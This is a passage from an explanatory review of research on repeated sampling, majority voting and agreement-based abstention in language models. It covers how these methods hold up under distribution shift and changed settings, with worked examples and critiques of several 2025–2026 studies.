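The third AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO 3) provides a practical test of these remedies. Each entry had five hours and one graphics processor to solve 50 olympiad-level problems. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports over 23 experiments, most of them with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The basic system attempted each problem eight times with the same prompt at temperature 1, let each attempt run code, and chose an answer by a vote that gave slightly more weight to confident answers. It solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs.

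Nitarach then replaced some of the eight prompts with instructions to try small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| All standard | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five standard, one of each other kind | 40 |
| Three standard, five others | 40 |
| Two of each kind | 38 |
| All small cases | 37 |
| All working backwards | 39 |
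| All classifying | 36 |

Nitarach concludes that more variety made the results steadily worse. The evidence for harm is weak, since each mixture had only one run and identical runs of the basic system solved anywhere from 34 to 42 problems. But there is also no sign of a benefit. With another prompt, which told the model to write code first, the system solved 41 problems in its first run, then 38 and 34. Changing the temperature didn't clearly help either. The system solved 38 problems at 0.5, 40 at 0.8 and 37 at 1.2.

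Nitarach's explanation is that sampling at temperature 1 already makes the errors independent, so varying the prompts adds nothing. The paper supports this with 19 estimates of the correlation between attempts, all of them negative. However, the formula gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts whatever the answers are, so the estimates can't show whether the errors are independent. A simpler explanation, which fits the scores at least as well, is that the other prompts were no better than the standard one and didn't turn enough wrong majorities into right ones.

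More attempts also made one result worse. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average with eight attempts per problem, but only 26 in a single run with 32. All the attempts shared the same five hours, so each of the 32 had less computing time, and the accuracy of a single attempt fell from 61% to 52%. In the earlier cases, by contrast, the harm came from extra votes making a wrong answer more certain. A shift to longer or harder problems could make the trade-off between the number of attempts and their accuracy more severe, because each attempt would need more time.

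According to an analysis by the competition's organisers, gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, and about 49 in 100 attempts. The 20-attempt figure is about six problems higher than the average score from voting among eight attempts. A better way of choosing among the answers might close part of that gap, but Nitarach did not test one.

### Different models

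None of these experiments combined votes from different models. As with prompts, mixing models helps a vote if they make different mistakes, and can hurt if they share one. Adding a weaker model can also make the vote less accurate. Suppose that, on a question with two possible answers, one model is right 80% of the time and another 60%. A majority vote of five samples from the stronger model is right 94% of the time. If two of the five come from the weaker model, the vote is right only 87% of the time, even if all the samples are independent.

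How often models share mistakes seems to depend on the task. In the Colombian law test described earlier, models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. By contrast, a DeepSeek model solved most of the rewritten problems that a search had found to make Llama-3.2-1B fail. The DeepSeek model was larger, though, and probably solved many of them simply because it was better at mathematics, so this result supports mixing models less than it appears to. Still, the contrast suggests that mixing models of similar strength would reduce mistakes caused by wording more than mistakes caused by gaps in knowledge that all the models share.

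## Does agreement between samples show that an answer is reliable?

An answer is more likely to be correct when samples agree on it, but a model can also repeat the same mistake. Agreement is still useful for deciding which questions a system should answer and which it should pass to a person. It is less certain that a rule for making this decision, tuned on familiar problems, keeps working after a distribution shift. The language-model studies of agreement don't vary the shift. The best evidence comes from changes in model settings and from image classifiers, so applying it to repeated sampling is an inference.

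### Answering only when samples agree

Besides choosing an answer, samples can help a system decide whether to give one at all. The system draws several samples, answers if enough of them agree, and otherwise abstains or asks for help. Its answering rate is the share of questions it answers, and its accuracy at that rate is the share of those answers that are right. (Studies of abstention often call the answering rate "coverage", but it is a different quantity from the coverage of repeated samples.)

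Suppose a system draws five samples on each of 100 questions. All five agree on 60 questions, and 57 of those answers are right. Four agree on another 25, and 20 of those are right. On the last 15, the most common answer is right five times. If the system always gives the most common answer, it gets 82% of the questions right. If it answers only when at least four samples agree, it answers 85% of the questions and gets 91% of those right. If it requires all five to agree, it answers 60% and gets 95% of those right, but it withholds 25 answers that would have been right.

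A shift's effect on such a rule depends on the errors the shift causes. The earlier example compared three shifts that each lowered single-sample accuracy from 80% to 50%. The table shows the results for each shift if the system answers only when at least four of five samples agree.

| Problems | Answering rate | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| Scattered errors | 19% | 99% |
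| One popular wrong answer | 92% | 50% |
| Half out of reach, same wrong answer every time | 100% | 50% |
| Half out of reach, wrong answers spread over ten | 50% | Over 99% |

When errors are scattered, the system rarely answers, but it is nearly always right when it does. When one wrong answer is popular, the system answers more often than before the shift and is wrong half the time. A sudden fall in the answering rate is therefore a useful warning, but a steady or rising rate doesn't show that the answers are still reliable. The last row shows that abstaining can help where voting can't, because disagreement between samples identifies the problems the model can't solve.

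### Entropy over the answers

A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the sampled answers,

−Σ p log p

where p is the share of samples that give each different answer. It is zero when all the samples agree. The five answers to the egg problem (18, 14, 18, 26 and 18) have an entropy of 0.95, using natural logarithms, and five different answers would have 1.61.

Longer answers can express the same meaning in different words. Semantic entropy therefore measures how much answers vary after grouping them by meaning, so "$18" and "eighteen dollars a day" count as the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it in a 2024 *Nature* paper to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

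Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested the simpler measure on final answers. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 130 prompts made up of grade-school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. Each model answered each prompt five times. All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 model-prompt pairs, and 9.5% of those answers were wrong. In the other 99, the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time.

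Abstaining whenever the samples disagreed raised accuracy from 80.6% to 90.5%, with 81% of questions answered. It avoided 61 of the 101 errors but also withheld 38 right answers. The samples all agreed on the other 40 errors, so no agreement threshold could have caught them.

A looser threshold, which also accepted four-to-one splits, answered 94.2% of questions with 84.2% accuracy. These figures imply that a four-to-one majority was right less than half the time. Arana and colleagues also report that the results didn't change for any threshold from 0 to 0.5, and conclude that the method needs little tuning. But five samples can't produce an entropy between zero and that of a four-to-one split, which is just over 0.5. Every threshold in that range therefore accepts only unanimous answers, so the results would have been equally stable on any data.

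Entropy detected errors best on the instruction-following tasks, where it was least needed. A program had already checked whether each response obeyed the instruction, so a system could have discarded the failures without using entropy. Given one wrong and one right answer chosen at random, the wrong one had the higher entropy 96% of the time on these tasks, compared with 68% for mathematics and 66% for multiple-choice questions, with ties counted as half.

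A system can also use disagreement to decide which questions to redo. When the models redid the disputed questions with step-by-step reasoning, overall accuracy rose to 92.3%. The 40 remaining errors match the number of unanimous mistakes, which never triggered a second attempt. Redoing every question with step-by-step reasoning gave 100% accuracy and used 29% more tokens, so much of the improvement came from the reasoning.

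### Rewriting the end of the reasoning

Another test of reliability is whether the model reaches the same answer again after rewriting part of its reasoning. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each chain of reasoning after 75% of its tokens and had the model write a new ending. Correct answers returned more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four tests (three mathematics contests and a set of olympiad-style science questions). With GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, 66.0% of correct answers returned and 22.3% of wrong ones did. The gap was smallest for a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the same questions, at 45.0% against 37.5%.

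Iwase and colleagues then gave more weight in the vote to answers that returned. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and that the correct one returns with probability r_c and the wrong one with probability r_w. With enough samples, the weighted vote is right if the share of correct samples is above

r_w / (r_c + r_w)

In an ordinary vote, the correct answer needs more than 50% of the samples to win. In the weighted vote, it would need slightly more than 25% at GPT-OSS-120B's rates and 45% at the Nemotron model's, so the weighting can overturn some wrong majorities. But these rates are averages over many problems. The weighting won't help when a model makes a particular mistake almost every time, because the wrong answer will also keep returning.

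Of the signals tested, this one best separated right from wrong samples in 15 of the 20 combinations. The weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than an ordinary vote to reach the accuracy at which the ordinary vote levelled off. The results don't show how the signal responds to a change of subject. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference between the two return rates was larger on science than on any of the mathematics contests, but for the Nemotron model it was much smaller.

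### What does a vote certificate guarantee?

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, give a rule for when to stop sampling. After each new answer, the rule tests whether the leading answer is reliably ahead of the runner-up, and also ahead of all the remaining answers combined. Sampling stops when both tests succeed. The chance of stopping on anything other than the model's most common answer is then at most ε, a limit that the user sets. If the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the rule needs about this many samples:

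[2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²] × ln(1/ε)

With ε at 5%, this is about 30 samples if the probabilities are 60% and 20%, and about 1,800 if they are 40% and 35%.

The guarantee does not mean that the answer is correct. On the earlier question about who makes the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The formula requires only 8 to 21 samples to certify that wrong answer, depending on how common the runner-up is. The certificate remains valid after a shift because it depends only on the samples drawn for the current question, but the shift can make the certified answer more likely to be wrong.

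Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also train models to give the same answer more often across samples, which reduces the number of samples that certification needs. Because this training doesn't use the correct answers, it can make a model repeat a wrong answer more often.

### Two labelled calls per question

A guarantee about accuracy requires some questions with known answers. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how much one can learn about yes-or-no decisions by asking a model each of these questions only twice.

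Let q be the model's chance of being right on a particular question. The share of single answers that are right, μ, estimates the average of q. The share of questions answered correctly both times, ν, estimates the average of q². A vote of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, so the only missing quantity is the average of q³. The other two averages restrict it to a limited range, which means that the accuracy of three votes must lie between

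ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν²/μ

The table applies these bounds to two models with the same single-sample accuracy.

| Both right | One right | Both wrong | One sample | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 30% | 5% | 80% | 87.5% to 89.4% |
| 78% | 4% | 18% | 80% | 78.4% to 81.9% |

The first model is inconsistent on many questions, so voting must help. The second mostly repeats its successes and failures, so voting can change little and might lower accuracy. In general, the results of these two calls guarantee that three votes will improve accuracy if and only if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none.

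Liu had Llama 3.1-8B judge twice whether pairs of questions were duplicates. In 6,144 trials, exactly one of the two answers was right in 2,310 and both were wrong in 966. After allowing for sampling error, these counts implied that a majority vote of three answers would raise accuracy by at least 0.70 percentage points. When Liu sampled a third answer in 1,024 of the trials, the gain was 3.22 points. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B at a low temperature gave two different answers to only about 0.6% of questions, so a three-answer vote could add at most 0.46 points.

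Voting can be guaranteed to improve accuracy in one setup and still be less accurate than a single answer in another. With a high temperature and randomly varied prompts, three votes raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 4.65 points to 81.15%. A single answer to a fixed, direct prompt was right 84.28% of the time on the same questions.

The bounds apply to one model, one way of sampling and one population of questions. Suppose a shift changed the first row of the table to 50% both right, 10% one right and 40% both wrong. Single-sample accuracy would be 55%, and a majority vote over three samples could score anywhere from 51% to 59%. Someone relying on the old validation data would still expect a large gain from voting.

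On a yes-or-no question, two answers differ only when one is right and the other is wrong. Liu proves that a majority vote of three answers changes accuracy by at most half the rate at which two answers differ. Asking each new question twice therefore gives an up-to-date limit on how much voting could change accuracy, even when the correct answers are unknown. It doesn't show whether voting will help or hurt.

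### Changing the settings

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one in, say, 90% of cases. To set it up, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and find a probability threshold that the correct option reaches 90% of the time. For a new question, the set contains every option that reaches the threshold. A system could answer when only one option does and ask for help when several do.

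The guarantee depends on the new probabilities behaving like those used to set the threshold. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 47%, 34% and 19% at temperature 2. For the same question, the same trained model gives them 77%, 21% and 2% at temperature 0.5. A threshold of 25% keeps the second option at temperature 2 but drops it at 0.5. If that option is correct, lowering the temperature removes the right answer from the set.

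Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect in eight small models. They varied the temperature and the quantization, which is how precisely a computer stores the model's numbers. They ran the models at temperature 0.5 and 4-bit precision with a target of 90%, and compared thresholds set under those settings with thresholds set under eleven others.

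| Test | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The table shows how often the sets contained the correct answer, averaged over the models. On a fourth test, the average effect was only a few points. Choosing the most cautious threshold from all twelve settings restored the target in nearly every case, but it made the sets larger and so less informative.

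Doula and Mühlhäuser used the models' probabilities rather than repeated samples, but temperature also affects how often samples agree. Suppose a model answers a two-option question with a single letter and chooses the wrong one 60% of the time at temperature 1. Five samples will all be wrong about 8% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong letter's probability rises to 69%, and all five samples will be wrong about 16% of the time. A rule for trusting unanimous answers therefore needs rechecking when the settings change, even if the questions stay the same.

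### Does consistency help under new shifts?

Kalita and Singh (2026) test this more directly on image classifiers. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, they made six mild changes to each image, such as rotating it by two degrees or blurring it slightly, and scored how stable the classifier's label and confidence were. Their score compares answers to altered inputs, whereas repeated sampling compares randomly sampled answers to the same input, so a distribution shift may affect the two differently.

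On ordinary images, consistency was less useful than the classifier's own confidence. Given one correctly classified image and one misclassified image, consistency ranked the correct one higher 82% of the time, compared with 88% for confidence. Consistency did better on images with added noise, which made the classifiers overconfident.

That advantage depended on having examples of the shift in advance. When Kalita and Singh used labelled examples of the same kind of noise to learn how to combine the two signals, adding consistency improved this ranking score by 13 percentage points. The improvement was 6.7 points with examples of other kinds of noise, 0.9 points with only clean images, and 0.2 points with examples of other families of corruption, such as blur.

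Wrong answers also stayed stable under some shifts. In a set of retinal scans, 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images showed drusen (deposits under the retina). One classifier recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong labels were as stable as its correct ones. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect with everyday pictures by removing 98% of the training images for two classes. Accuracy on those classes fell from 77% to 9%, but the stability of the labels fell only from 87% to 82%.

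Language models can make errors that appear in only some samples, and they can also repeat the same error across samples. Models failed some rewritten problems about half the time on retesting, so their samples on those problems would often disagree. Disagreement would not reveal the false consensus that can follow distillation, because the samples agree on a wrong answer.

### Accurate votes and dependable answers

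A majority vote over a model's samples can be accurate even when its single answers are unreliable. If the model is right 80% of the time on every problem, a vote of 25 samples is right over 99.9% of the time. But if someone asks it four questions, once each, all four answers will be right only 41% of the time.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measure this dependability on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that may have different answers. The researchers collected six answers to each question. If c of them are right, the chance that four drawn from the six are all right is

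C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

If five of six answers to a question are right, single-sample accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four answers drawn from the six without replacement are all right is only 33%. Multiplying these chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but on average they got all 16 tries right on 85.8% of questions. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, a model with 97% accuracy would have got all 16 right on 61% of questions. The actual scores were higher because failures clustered on certain questions.

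That clustering also limits how much voting can help. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time with one sample, and its coverage with four was 97.9%, so a vote among four samples could have added at most 0.1 points. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, coverage rose from 68.7% to 83.6%, which left more room for voting to help.

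Models that answered one question reliably could also fail a close variant. Among the twelve best models, most question families with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while failures on the other three questions were rare.

These scores probably understate everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. They also found the original questions and their variants about equally hard, so the test measures consistency across small changes more than it measures how much accuracy drops under distribution shift.

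Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's chance of getting all 16 answers right from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.
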